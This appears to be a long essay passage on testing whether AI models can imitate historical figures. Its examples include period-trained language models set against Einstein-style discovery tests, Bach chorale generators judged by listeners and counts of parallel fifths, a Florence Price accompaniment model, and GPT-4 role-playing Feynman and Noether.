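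The comparison is partly unfair to the old models, because the exams use modern language and assume some modern science. Levine and colleagues trained a second model with Talkie's design and the same amount of computing, but on text from the web. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between the two models, which already performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Luo and colleagues instead had Claude rewrite 2,048 items from a test of everyday common sense as older prose, so that someone baking cookies might bake biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Talkie scored 52.3% on the rewritten items, nearly matching Qwen3.

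The loss of ability is therefore smaller than ARC suggests, though still large for anything that needs scientific knowledge. A related experiment shows what a period-trained model can do with an idea that is new to it. Talkie has hardly any way of knowing Python, unlike the Beethoven persona, which had to act baffled by it. Levine and colleagues showed models of Talkie's kind a few sample programs and gave them 100 tries at writing each new one. The correct programs were all single lines or small changes to a sample. In the best example, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That takes some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but it is far from inventing a theory.

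### An old library has no single date

Benjamin Breen objects that old training text doesn't give a model one coherent vantage point, a problem that would remain even if the filters were perfect. People living in 1930 knew what year it was and regarded 1860 as their grandparents' world. A model trained on everything up to 1930 has no such position in time, and Talkie's typical guess that the current year is about 1860 reflects this.

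TypewriterLM's definitions of common words show the same mixture. Its training text runs from 1700 to 1913 and is mostly from the nineteenth century. It defines a train as cars behind a locomotive, and a wheel as something "revolved by a locomotive". But it defines a coach as a covered vehicle pulled by two horses, and its definition of matches has nothing to do with fire. Luo and colleagues present these definitions as a first look at how meanings changed, and one prompt per word can't show much. Still, a single English speaker would be unlikely to give all four definitions.

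For a Kelvin persona set in 1862, TypewriterLM has too much hindsight, because its training period includes his paper, Perry's attack on it and the first decade of work on radioactive heat. GPT-1900's training text excludes most of the work on radioactivity but still includes Perry's attack. TimeCapsuleLLM comes closest to the right date, but it couldn't correctly explain and date a single event. Builders could train a separate model for every cutoff, as economic historians have done with the Ranke-4B family, whose cutoffs fall at intervals between 1913 and 1946. That would control where the text ends, but it wouldn't teach the model that a book from 1790 was out of date by 1862, which Kelvin knew without thinking about it.

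By itself, training on period text replaces a generic modern expert with a composite of everyone who was published at the time, including both Kelvin and Lyell. A prompt that gives the date, or fine-tuning on one person's papers, might narrow that mixture a good deal.

### Two versions of the Einstein test

The composite is enough for some researchers, because they care about what a model can discover rather than whom it resembles. According to IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this kind at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026. He suggested training a system with a knowledge cutoff of about 1911 and seeing whether it could "come up with general relativity like Einstein did". (The transcript gives the date of Einstein's theory as 1950, a slip for 1915.) Hassabis considered this a true test of artificial general intelligence,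 which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human, and said that AI systems at the time of the talk could not pass it.

程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports a second version of the test, in which Hassabis proposed giving a model only the science from before 1901 and asking it for the papers Einstein published in 1905 on special relativity, the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion.

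Rediscovering general relativity is a different test for a model with a 1911 cutoff than for one with a 1900 cutoff. By the end of 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, the idea that someone in a closed box can't distinguish gravity from steady acceleration. He had also used that principle to predict that the Sun bends starlight. All this could be in the 1911 model's training data, leaving it to supply the remaining four years of work, while the 1900 model would have to supply the starting points as well.

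A model could read the journals in which Einstein followed his colleagues' work and published his replies only if it knew German. Talkie was trained mostly on English text and TypewriterLM entirely on it, so neither was trained on those journals. Their training therefore doesn't give them "the evidence Einstein had", whether or not later text has leaked into it.

### GPT-1900 and the photoelectric effect

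Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to the second version. His project, Machina Mirabilis, aimed to test whether a model trained on no text from after 1900 could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. The model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters.

Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes how one version was trained. The model was first trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then trained further on physics texts and fine-tuned on physics examples. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. Each problem presented an observation that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, and the model had to reason about why.

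The photoelectric effect is one of these. Light that falls on a metal can knock electrons out of it. If light is a continuous wave, brighter light should throw the electrons out with more energy. In fact it throws out more electrons, each with no more energy than before. Einstein's explanation in 1905 was that light of frequency ν delivers its energy in packets of size hν, where h is Planck's constant. An electron absorbs one packet, spends an amount W on escaping from the metal, and leaves with at most

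E = hν − W

Brightness changes the number of packets but not their size.

GPT-1900's best-known answer came close to part of this. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), which draws on a feature in *Nature*, reports that the model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses. Nothing further came of this idea, and most of the model's attempts failed. It produced plausible-sounding physics that imitated the old texts without connecting the observations.

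Even the good answer may depend less on the evidence than it seems to. In the late 1890s George Stokes explained X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen had just discovered, as a mass of independent pulses in the aether. A model that had absorbed his theory could apply it to ordinary light and seem to be approaching quantum mechanics, even though Stokes's pulses were disturbances in a wave, with no fixed packet of energy and no link to frequency. Stokes published in English before 1900, and Hla has released the corpus, so somebody could check how much of his work is in it. Finding the relation between energy and frequency would be real progress, because that relation explains the electrons.

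### How much the prompts and the grader supplied

The card reports a physics score of 0.58 without identifying the scale or the grader. It also shows that this figure is a maximum, because Hla chose the point in training at which the evaluation score peaked. Version 6 was one of at least eleven versions, and he names version 11 as the best. Picking the highest of many scores on the same evaluation makes a model look better than it would on new problems.

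The reward is the larger concern. The card names REINFORCE, a standard method that in its basic form changes the model's weights *w* after each answer by

Δw = η (r − b) ∇ log p(answer)

Here *r* is the reward for the answer, *b* is a running estimate of the usual reward, and η sets the step size. The last factor is the direction that makes this answer more probable. The update makes similar answers more likely when *r* is above *b*, and less likely when it is below.

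The training text can stay free of quanta because this formula adds no sentences about them. But whoever decides on *r* knows which explanation physicists later accepted. If answers about packets of light score slightly higher than answers about vibrations in the aether, thousands of small corrections will lead the model to packets, whether or not it can work out why the electrons' behavior requires them. Einstein had no grader who already knew the answer, and the referees he did have were often unconvinced.

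One control would be to train a second copy of GPT-1900 on the same problems but reward it for a wrong theory of similar complexity. If it became just as fluent in the wrong theory, the fluency would be coming from the grader rather than the evidence. Another control would be to leave one whole phenomenon out of the training, such as the fall in solids' heat capacity at low temperatures, and see whether the model extends the idea of energy packets to it, as Einstein did in 1907. Hla doesn't appear to have published either control.

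Fine-tuning can also introduce modern ideas. Luo and colleagues note that a modern language model freely wrote the replies used to teach GPT-1900 to follow instructions. The physics version builds on a separate set of examples. If a modern model wrote those too, it may have demonstrated how to treat an anomaly as a reason to abandon a theory, which most physicists of 1900 did not do.

The prompts can also give the model part of Einstein's own reasoning. In 1902, Philipp Lenard established that brighter light doesn't give the electrons more energy, so a corpus that stops at 1900 can't contain his result and the prompt has to supply it. Supplying it is fair, since Einstein knew it. A prompt that added that the energy rises steadily with frequency would give the model more than Einstein had, because he predicted this and Robert Millikan confirmed it about ten years later. For general relativity,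 Hla gave the model the thought experiment of a person in an accelerating lift, which illustrates the equivalence principle. That idea was Einstein's own, and by most accounts it was the crucial one.

Choosing a list of anomalies also means deciding which oddities matter. The physics journals of 1900 were full of results that didn't fit, and most turned out to be bad measurements or minor complications. 张 makes a similar point about Max Planck, who could have stopped at a formula for the radiation from hot bodies that matched experiments well, but kept asking what lay behind it. Recognising an important problem is a different skill from solving it. In a lecture in April 1900, Kelvin named two "clouds" over physics: the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, and the way theory shared out energy among molecules. Both problems contributed to the development of relativity and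 quantum theory, but Kelvin solved neither. A model could be tested on recognising important problems alone, by giving it a few hundred genuine puzzles from 1900 and asking which it would work on.

### Whether a model trained on text could make the jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks current language models cannot pass the test. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) draws on a letter in which Einstein drew discovery as a cycle. An intuitive jump leads from sense experience to a set of axioms, and the axioms lead to consequences that experiments can check. Zahavy matches this cycle to three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction draws a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain what one has seen. He grants that a modern model could plausibly do the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but he calls language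 models "structurally incapable" of the jump needed to produce those assumptions.

Zahavy argues that induction would not have led to general relativity. Before 1915 there were almost no observations specific to the theory, so a system that works by compressing data would have had no reason to look for it. He suggests that models need an internal simulation of the physical world, in which they could imagine something like Einstein's lift before turning it into axioms.

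The premise about scarce data seems right, but it doesn't quite support his conclusion. Einstein also had a contradiction between two theories to work from. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Anyone who has read both theories can find that conflict without the physical experience of standing in a lift. Whether a text model could get from the conflict to the right axioms is an empirical question, and a case study of one physicist isn't enough to justify the word "structurally".

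An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gives him some support. They gave an AI model many imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model found patterns good enough for prediction but missed the single rule behind them. By 张's account, it implied a different law of gravity for each system, and all of them were wrong. Neither a leak nor the grader could explain this failure.

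A result from mathematics is evidence against the idea that AI models are generally unable to form new concepts. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, though he added that it was combining ideas already in the literature. Zahavy could reply that the axioms are given in advance in mathematics but not in physics.

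GPT-1900's failure does little to decide between them. It was given the lift, so it had at least the raw material for the jump, and what remained was mostly the deduction that Zahavy thinks a modern model could manage. But GPT-1900 can only guess at the harder questions in a school science exam, so it was unlikely to manage that deduction. Large modern models might, but they have all read about relativity. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A fair test of a model as capable as today's best may need either far more old text than anyone has found or a way to learn much more from the text that exists.

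### Einstein's wrong turnings

Hassabis would have good reason to be impressed if a clean model produced the equations of general relativity, but historians still would not know whether it had reasoned like Einstein. David Hilbert reached essentially the same equations at almost the same time, in late 1915, by a more mathematical route. Hendrik Lorentz had most of the equations of special relativity before Einstein did, so a grader who checked only the formulas could not tell the two men apart. Lorentz regarded the "local time" his formulas gave for a moving system as a mathematical convenience, whereas Einstein took it to be what moving clocks really show.

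Einstein's mistakes distinguish him better. In his paper of 1911 he calculated how far the Sun should bend a ray of starlight that just grazes it. With G for the gravitational constant, M and R for the Sun's mass and radius, and c for the speed of light, his argument gives an angle of

2GM/(c²R)

which he put at 0.83 arcseconds. He had allowed for gravity's effect on time but not for its effect on space. The finished theory includes both and gives exactly twice as much, 4GM/(c²R), or about 1.75 arcseconds. A persona of Einstein set in 1911 should therefore give the smaller figure and derive it from the equivalence principle. A generic expert would give 1.75, or would give 0.83 and hint that a factor of two might be missing.

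In 1912 and 1913 Einstein wrote down equations close to those of his final theory and discarded them, apparently because he thought they couldn't reproduce Newton's theory where gravity is weak. With the mathematician Marcel Grossmann he published a different theory, now called the *Entwurf* or "outline". He and his friend Michele Besso tried it on the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. The new theory accounted for only 18 of those arcseconds, but Einstein did not abandon it. He found an argument that equations of the kind he had discarded were impossible in principle, and he defended the *Entwurf* until the autumn of 1915.

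As with Kelvin's estimate, a test that rewards the right answer would count all of that as failure, and reinforcement learning would train the habit out of the model. A test of whether a model follows Einstein's reasoning would have to give it his position in 1913, including the bad result for Mercury, and check whether it kept the theory and why. Einstein's stubbornness, unlike Kelvin's, ended after two years, so a faithful persona would also have to give up the theory at the right point.

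## Composers: sounding like Bach and working like Bach

Einstein's papers and letters record his wrong turns, but only a few specialists can tell whether a model's physics resembles his. Music is more convenient to test. Composers' works survive in large numbers, a listener can compare an imitation with the original in seconds, and a computer can count many stylistic habits. Some composers also left evidence of how they worked. Beethoven filled sketchbooks with rejected versions of his themes, and Bach, who left few sketches, made corrections in his manuscripts. An evaluator can therefore ask separately whether a model's music sounds like Bach's and whether the model's way of composing was at all similar to his.

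Researchers have mostly tested whether models' music sounds like Bach, usually with his chorales. These are hymns of about a minute for soprano, alto, tenor and bass. The soprano sings a tune the congregation already knew, and Bach composed the other three parts.

### How DeepBach fills in a chorale

DeepBach, released in 2016, is a set of neural networks designed mainly to write chorales. Hadjeres, Pachet and Nielsen trained it on 352 of Bach's chorales (*DeepBach*, 2017). The program divides time into quarter-beat steps, and at each step every voice either starts a new note or holds its last one.

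To harmonise a hymn, DeepBach keeps the soprano's tune and fills the other three voices with random notes. It then picks a voice *i* and a step *t* at random and redraws the note there from the probabilities

p_i(note at *t* | the surrounding notes, the beat, the ends of phrases)

The surrounding notes are those in all four voices up to four beats before or after. A note that clashes with its neighbours is unlikely to be drawn, so after enough redraws the noise turns into chords and singable lines.

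Hadjeres and colleagues see one resemblance to human practice. DeepBach uses the notes that come after a gap as well as those before it, and people harmonising a tune often start from the chords that end a phrase and work backwards. But DeepBach starts with random notes and changes them in random order, and nobody supposes that Bach did that. The paper also says that the purpose of reharmonising a hymn is to give its text more power or new insight. Bach had the text in front of him, but DeepBach is not given it.

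### What the listeners heard

For the listening test, DeepBach and two simpler models generated new lower parts for 50 chorales they had not trained on. The team cut two 12-second extracts from each version, including Bach's own, and played them with the same organ sound. The 1,272 participants heard one extract at a time and voted "Bach" or "Computer". Among the participants, 261 seldom listened to classical music, 646 were music lovers or musicians, and 365 were composition students or professional musicians.

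About half the votes on DeepBach's extracts were for Bach. Listeners with more training were better at distinguishing the computer's extracts from the real ones, though the paper shows this only in a chart, without percentages. Sony CSL's *DeepBach* (2016), an announcement from the laboratory where two of the researchers worked, said that more than half of *professional* listeners were convinced, but the paper gives no such figure.

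The 50% score should be compared with how often listeners credited Bach with his own music, which was only 75% of the time according to a *Technology Review* report quoted by The Futures Centre. If each extract gives the listener a noisy impression of likeness, as assumed earlier for the Dennett quiz, the real extracts sounded more like Bach by about 0.67 standard deviations on average. A listener who heard both versions side by side would then pick Bach's about 68% of the time. This estimate is rough, because the magazine counted more than 1,600 listeners and may have used a different set of votes, but it suggests that people could hear a difference.

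The extracts also made the test easier for the program, because one of the four voices was the authentic hymn tune and 12 seconds is too short to show whether a whole piece is coherent. *JS Fake Chorales* (Peracha, 2021) removed both advantages by having another specialised program write 500 complete chorales from scratch, and used all of them in the test. Listeners could replay a genuine chorale for reference and learned after each vote whether they had been right. Across 6,810 responses, they attributed 47.6% of the real chorales and 42.7% of the fakes to Bach.

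Peracha summarises this as listeners doing about 7% better than guessing, but that figure covers only the machine's pieces. Averaged over the real and machine-written pieces, listeners were right about 52.5% of the time. Musical education made no clear difference. Even those who said they had a postgraduate degree specialising in Bach attributed 54.2% of the real pieces and 51.2% of the fakes to him. That result is hard to trust, because roughly two thirds of the participants were paid online workers and nobody checked their qualifications. Participants also heard every piece on a synthesised piano at the same speed, which hides much of what a specialist would listen for.

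Listeners may even prefer the imitation. *Subjective Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Symbolic Music Composition* (Hernandez-Olivan, Abadias Puyuelo and Beltran, 2022) found that participants rated DeepBach's music higher overall than real Bach chorales. Only five of the 98 raters were professionals, and each person heard just one piece from each source. As with the imitation panellists on *Question Time*, a higher rating doesn't mean the imitation is more like the original.

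*Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes a specialised model trained to imitate Beethoven and reports that 56.6% of listeners found the model's piece more human-like than a real one. Of 20 highly trained musicians, nine correctly identified the human piece, nine chose the machine's and two were unsure. This sample is too small to support the paper's conclusion that even experts could not tell the pieces apart, because a nine–nine split is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 74%.

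### Parallel fifths

A listening test is a poor way to find out which of Bach's habits an imitation has picked up. Counting how often a habit occurs works better, and a convenient one to count is a habit that every harmony student learns to avoid.

If the tenor sings G and the soprano sings the D above it, they are a perfect fifth apart. If the tenor then steps down to F while the soprano steps down to C, they are still a fifth apart and have moved in *parallel fifths*. Parallel octaves are the same kind of movement between voices an octave apart. Milne Publishing's textbook *Diatonic Polyphony and Functional Harmony* explains that notes a fifth or an octave apart blend so well that a listener may stop hearing two separate voices. Composers in Bach's style therefore almost always avoided both.

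Bach did write some parallel fifths and octaves. Moraitis (2011), in *Konvention, Intention und Konstruktion*, searched 996 late-baroque chorale settings by computer. In the 251 settings from Bach's own works, he found 47 plain parallels (31 fifths and 16 octaves), or about one for every five settings. By his list, they occur in 36 settings, so the other 215 (86%) have none.

A single chorale without parallels is therefore what one would expect from Bach. A large batch without any is another matter. If each chorale were a random draw from those 251, the probability of finding no parallels in *n* chorales would be

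(215/251)ⁿ

If a program broke the rule as often as Bach did, in about one chorale in seven, the chance of it never breaking the rule would be about 4.5% over 20 chorales and roughly one in five million over 100. A program that wrote 100 chorales without breaking the rule would therefore be following it more strictly than Bach did, and in this respect would imitate him less well than a program that broke it at his rate.

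The number of chorales needed depends on what counts as a parallel fifth or octave. Luke Dahn's *Consecutive Fifths & Octaves in the Bach Chorales* finds 54 in more than 400 chorales, but 29 fall between the end of one phrase and the start of the next, where they hardly matter. The other 25 occur within phrases, about one in every 224 bars. At that rate, an evaluator would need to see around 50 chorales without any before becoming suspicious.

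Automatic graders can easily miss this kind of excessive correctness. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Bach or Mock?*, built a grader that compares a chorale with Bach's chorales on features such as pitch, rhythm and harmony. For each feature *f*, it measures the distance between the two distributions, and the grade is the weighted sum

g = Σ w_f × distance_f

where a lower grade means closer to Bach. For parallels, the weight is the chorale's rate of errors per note divided by Bach's rate. A chorale with no parallels gets a weight of zero and so no penalty. That is fair for one chorale, but a program that never wrote any would get a perfect mark on this feature every time.

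The model that Fang and colleagues tested had the opposite fault: it wrote too many parallels. Given one real and one generated chorale, their grader picked Bach's 92.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for human experts. The human figure represents only 13 correct answers out of 15, because five experts judged three pairs each.

Avoiding errors doesn't produce Bach's style. Hadjeres and colleagues describe a 1988 program that harmonised hymns with about 300 handwritten rules. Some of its short examples were flawless, but its creator admitted that the results "do not sound like Bach", apart from occasional patterns.

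### Where Bach broke the rule, and why

A good test of a model would check where its parallels occur as well as how many there are, because a program could match Bach's rate by placing them at random. Bach used the G–F and D–C example above at the ends of phrases, where the soprano reaches its final note slightly early, just as the tenor moves down to add tension to the chord beneath. Nine of Dahn's 25 mid-phrase cases have this form. Moraitis finds it ten times in five settings, four of them in a single chorale. He also largely confirms an earlier theorist's observation that fifths within a phrase include at least one dissonant note, avoid the main beats and don't involve the bass.

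It would also help to know which parallel octaves and fifths Bach intended. He used one pair of octaves in two related settings of the same hymn, and again when the music repeats, so Moraitis rules out an oversight. Bach evidently regarded others as mistakes. In an early version of the chorale that ends the cantata *Gelobet seist du, Jesu Christ*, the alto and bass move in octaves twice in a row, and Bach later rewrote the passage. In the fifth Brandenburg Concerto he changed the viola part, probably to remove two parallel octaves with the solo violin, but the change created six consecutive fifths with the harpsichord.

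These corrections are the best evidence here of how Bach worked. DeepBach also changes notes repeatedly, but it picks them at random, whereas Bach went back to a particular passage because something in it bothered him. In the concerto, he fixed one fault but missed another. A listener who heard only the finished music would learn nothing about either process.

The hymn's words could also influence the composer's choice of notes. Bach's contemporary Telemann wrote parallel octaves on the words "falscher Lehr", or "false teaching", and Moraitis thinks the connection is obvious. DeepBach could write the same notes, but not because of what the words mean.

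Later editing has altered the ground truth for Bach's chorales, as the footnotes did for Kelvin's reprinted paper. Bach's son Carl Philipp Emanuel collected the chorales for an edition printed between 1784 and 1787. Where the originals survive, Moraitis finds that the editing removed 16 parallels and left six. According to Dahn, the usual method was to delay one voice by a quarter of a beat so that the two no longer moved together. A model trained on that edition would learn from the corrected versions, and a test based on it would reward the model for avoiding parallels more strictly than Bach did.

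### The Florence Price model

Bach's chorales are unusually uniform and widely used in the field. Florence Price, an American composer who died in 1953, is a harder case. In 1933 she became the first African American woman to have a symphony performed by a major orchestra. Much of her music was missing until 2009, when hundreds of her papers were found in her old summer cottage. *The Florence Price Art Song Dataset and Piano Accompaniment Generator* (He, Malandro and Shadle, 2025) releases 112 of her songs, transcribed by hand.

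They used these songs to fine-tune a general music model to write piano accompaniments in Price's style for any melody. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting model on 1,356 songs by nineteenth-century composers. This baseline corresponds to a generic expert, because it can accompany a song but not specifically in Price's style. The Bach listening tests had no such control.

Each model wrote seven accompaniments for each of 20 melodies, 10 by Price and 10 popular tunes. Before testing the Price model on one of her melodies, the team retrained it without that song. Two judges, who didn't know which model had written which accompaniment, chose the one in each pair that better reflected Price's style. They picked the Price model's accompaniment in 60% of comparisons on her melodies (82 of 137) and 72% on popular tunes (99 of 137).

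The judges were two of the paper's three authors: He, who had transcribed the songs, and Shadle, who keeps a catalogue of Price's works. The team explained that outsiders familiar with this music would be hard to find. Both judges are experts, but they had also worked out a list of Price's typical features and presumably hoped to hear them. The evidence is also weaker than the number of comparisons suggests, since both judges heard the same accompaniments to the same 20 melodies.

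The judges also noted "hard" errors, which were serious clashes of harmony or incoherent melodies, and "soft" errors, which made sense but sounded odd.

| | Price model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hard errors | 67 | 47 |
| Soft errors | 68 | 57 |
| Accompaniments with no errors | 45.7% | 57.1% |

The model that sounded more like Price therefore made more mistakes, which He and colleagues attribute to the small number of songs. Another possible reason is that Price's songs are full of surprising chords and notes from outside the key, so some of the "errors" may be things she would have written. The judges didn't mark her real accompaniments in the same way, so nobody knows how many errors they would have found in those. Without that figure, one can't say whether 45.7% is too low or too high.

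The test also never compared a generated accompaniment with Price's own. The paper makes that comparison for only one bar of her song *Rhapsody*, where Price and the baseline both wrote an F sharp major chord. The Price model wrote B flat major, which He and colleagues found encouraging because it reflects her taste for surprising harmony, but Price herself had chosen the less surprising chord. One bar proves very little, and composers could often have chosen differently. The example does show how a model can exaggerate a composer's best-known trait and be praised for it. Counting how often the harmony leaves the key in Price's accompaniments and in the model's for the same melodies would show whether this happens regularly.

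### Asking a language model to be the composer

Writing music and explaining it are separate abilities, and success at one is no evidence of the other. DeepBach and the Price model write notes but can't explain them, while a chatbot playing Bach could offer explanations without writing any convincing music. The trained Beethoven persona described earlier only talked, since its builders never asked it to compose.

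Few tests published in 2025 or 2026 seem to ask a general language model to compose as a named composer or to explain musical choices as one. One of the nearest, *Text2Score* (2026), includes a system in which several copies of GPT-5.1 collaborate on a score. Listeners judged how well the music followed the prompt and whether it resembled a professional composer's work, but not whether it resembled a particular composer's. The survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) lists tests of musical knowledge and reasoning. It reports that GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 could not develop motifs or build musical forms, but both models are now long out of date.

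*Verifier-Guided Twelve-Tone Composition* (2026) separates rules from style. Twelve-tone music uses all twelve notes of the octave in a fixed order, so a program can check whether a piece follows the method. A language model wrote the pieces, and software found violations and had them repaired. Five composers and theorists compared the results with the model's raw output. The 95% intervals for how often they preferred the repaired version were 72.5% to 95% for following the rules and 60% to 77.5% for style. The intervals overlap slightly, but they suggest that the repairs improved style less than rule-following.

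Famous anecdotes would complicate a test of a composer persona's explanations. *Playing by the Rules*, a radio script, quotes a memoir in which Ferdinand Ries recalls telling Beethoven that one of Beethoven's early quartets contained two beautiful-sounding fifths. According to Ries, Beethoven asked who had forbidden them, Ries named several theorists, and Beethoven replied that he allowed them. Any capable model can probably repeat this story, so it would be more informative to show the persona an unfamiliar passage with parallel fifths, ask whether it would keep them, and check whether its reasons apply to that passage.

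Vocabulary is a simpler check. The blog WTF Bach, in *Parallel Fifths in Bach*, points out that Roman-numeral chord labels and the term "countersubject" came after Bach, so a persona that used them would be using later theory. According to Moraitis, the ban on parallels dates from the late Middle Ages, and Bach's corrections suggest that he usually respected it. The blog's claim that Bach could never have conceived of a "rule" as we do therefore goes too far if it means he had no rule about parallels. A Bach persona could mention the ban without anachronism, but it should also be willing to defend the exceptions he left in.

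Bach's corrections could test both abilities. Researchers could give a model the early version of the cantata chorale, ask it to revise the passage as Bach and explain the changes, then score the notes and the explanation separately. Bach's revision would be the ground truth for the notes, provided the model hadn't memorised it, but there is no ground truth for the explanation because Bach left no reason for the correction.

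Experts would have to judge the rest, and they may not agree when the candidates are similar. In *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026), 14 music experts rated 2,748 clips from 31 music generators. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement between one expert's ratings and the average of the others' was 0.605 across all clips, but only 0.252 among clips from the same generator. The experts were rating general quality, which is probably easier to judge than likeness to Bach.

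## Feynman and Noether: does a famous name improve the answers?

The tests of imitation Bach measure likeness. Many people who put a famous name in a prompt care little about likeness and hope for a better answer. Here, "better" means correct, whether or not the famous person would have given that answer.

In *Guided scenarios with simulated expert personae*, Van Buren (2023) made an early and enthusiastic case for having language models role-play experts. Van Buren, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argued that a model learns how particular people behave as well as many facts, so a user could assemble teams of simulated experts to do intellectual work. In his main demonstration, GPT-4 played Richard Feynman and Emmy Noether at a whiteboard, working on an optics experiment published after GPT-4's training data ended.

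### The whiteboard conversation

Light passing through two neighbouring slits produces bright and dark bands, because the waves from the slits reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. The new experiment was a version of this in time, which Van Buren describes as a single slit that opens at two different moments. Its bands appear across the light's frequencies.

When he typed "tell me about double slit time diffraction", ChatGPT replied that the term wasn't widely recognised but might refer to waves passing through one slit at two different times.

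For the staged version, Van Buren first asked GPT-3.5 for two dead physicists, one male and one female, with expertise in quantum mechanics and symmetry. It suggested Feynman and Noether. He then wrote a scene for GPT-4 in which Feynman and "Elly" Noether (a slip for Emmy) want to discuss the new paper, but a graduate student has taken the journal. The scene included an explanation of the idea of one slit open at two moments, a whiteboard and markers, and an opening line for Feynman about writing down the photons' wavefunction.

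The Feynman persona wrote a wave for each opening and added them:

Ψ = A₁e^(i(kx − ωt₁)) + A₂e^(i(kx − ωt₂))

Here A₁ and A₂ are the strengths of the waves, t₁ and t₂ are the moments of opening, and k and ω describe how the wave varies in space and time. The squared size of Ψ gives the probability of detecting a photon. According to Van Buren, the model got this step wrong. (The formula he prints at that point is correct, so the mistake was presumably in dialogue he left out.) He typed a line for Noether telling Feynman so, and the model then reached

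P = A₁² + A₂² + 2A₁A₂ cos(ω(t₂ − t₁))

The last term produces the bands. Still typing as Noether, Van Buren suggested considering the frequency content, and later letting the slit stay open for more than an instant. GPT-4 applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. For openings lasting T₁ and T₂ it arrived at

P = A₁² sinc²(ωT₁/2) + A₂² sinc²(ωT₂/2) + 2A₁A₂ sinc(ωT₁/2) sinc(ωT₂/2) cos[2kx − ω(t₁ − t₂)]

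where sinc(z) means sin(z)/z. The Feynman persona then wrote a Python program to plot this, and the plot looked very like the published one.

Van Buren calls the result a full solution, but the 2kx doesn't belong in it. Both waves contain the same factor e^(ikx), which cancels when you take the squared magnitude, as it did in the earlier formula. The program set *x* to zero, so the mistake didn't affect the plot. The Noether persona then confidently interpreted the algebra mistake as showing that the pattern depends on position.

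### What the names contributed

In the plain prompt, Van Buren asked for a description, not a derivation. The staged version added a definition of the problem, a first step, a request for mathematical notation, many more turns and a human who corrected mistakes. He didn't run the same scene without the names, so his comparison can't show what the names contributed.

He also supplied some of the most important ideas. While typing as Noether, he introduced the frequency content and the width of the slit, which turn a textbook sum into something like the published result. When the model played Noether itself, it began by telling Feynman "Yes, that's correct". The scene did supply the idea of one slit at two times, but ChatGPT's plain answer had already included it.

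The characters were not faithful either. Feynman died in 1988, three years before the first release of Python, but his persona recommended two Python libraries. The trained Beethoven persona had been taught to respond to that sort of request with confusion. A faithful Feynman could have done the algebra, because the derivation uses only physics he knew, but he could not have written the program.

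Van Buren's other demonstration lacks the same control. He had GPT-3.5 play Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson and check a false claim about who had funded a ventilator project. In nine runs out of ten, the detectives found the claim unsupported. But the prompt included the evidence, none of which mentioned the supposed funders, and he doesn't report asking the model to check the claim against that evidence without playing the detectives.

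Asking a model to reason step by step can greatly improve its answers without any character. Romanov and Niederer (2025), in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, list a result in which this raised a model's score on arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) reports that role-play beat plain prompts on most of 12 benchmarks, and suggests that it works by triggering the same step-by-step reasoning. If so, asking a 2023 model to play a physicist was an indirect way of getting it to show its working. But Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, found that role-play prompts made Llama 3 worse on 7 of 12 datasets.

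Dialogue may help even without a famous name. In *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 invent a cast of unnamed specialists for each task and make them criticise its drafts. This raised its score on logic puzzles from 57.7% to 68.3%, but ordinary step-by-step prompting achieved about three quarters of that gain, reaching 65.8%. The cast had a larger advantage over step-by-step prompting when GPT-4 had to write a story that included the answers to ten trivia questions. It raised the score from 77.0% to 84.7%, while step-by-step prompting lowered it to 68.5%. The prompt for the cast also contained two worked examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

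Models trained to reason now produce something like this dialogue unprompted. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 with that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, across 8,262 problems. R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to switch perspective. The paper also found that small models improved faster at an arithmetic game, particularly early on, if they had first trained on conversations rather than monologues. Its explanation emphasises disagreement between the voices, but in the whiteboard scene the disagreement that mattered came from the human.

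*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) comes closest to separating the effect of personas from the effect of discussion. GPT-4.1 teams whose members had different personas scored 0.267 for creativity, compared with 0.269 for teams without personas. The personas made the ideas more useful but less novel, and the two effects cancelled out. The study measured creativity, not accuracy, but the result suggests that discussion can provide much of its benefit without personas.

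### Expert personas without the famous names

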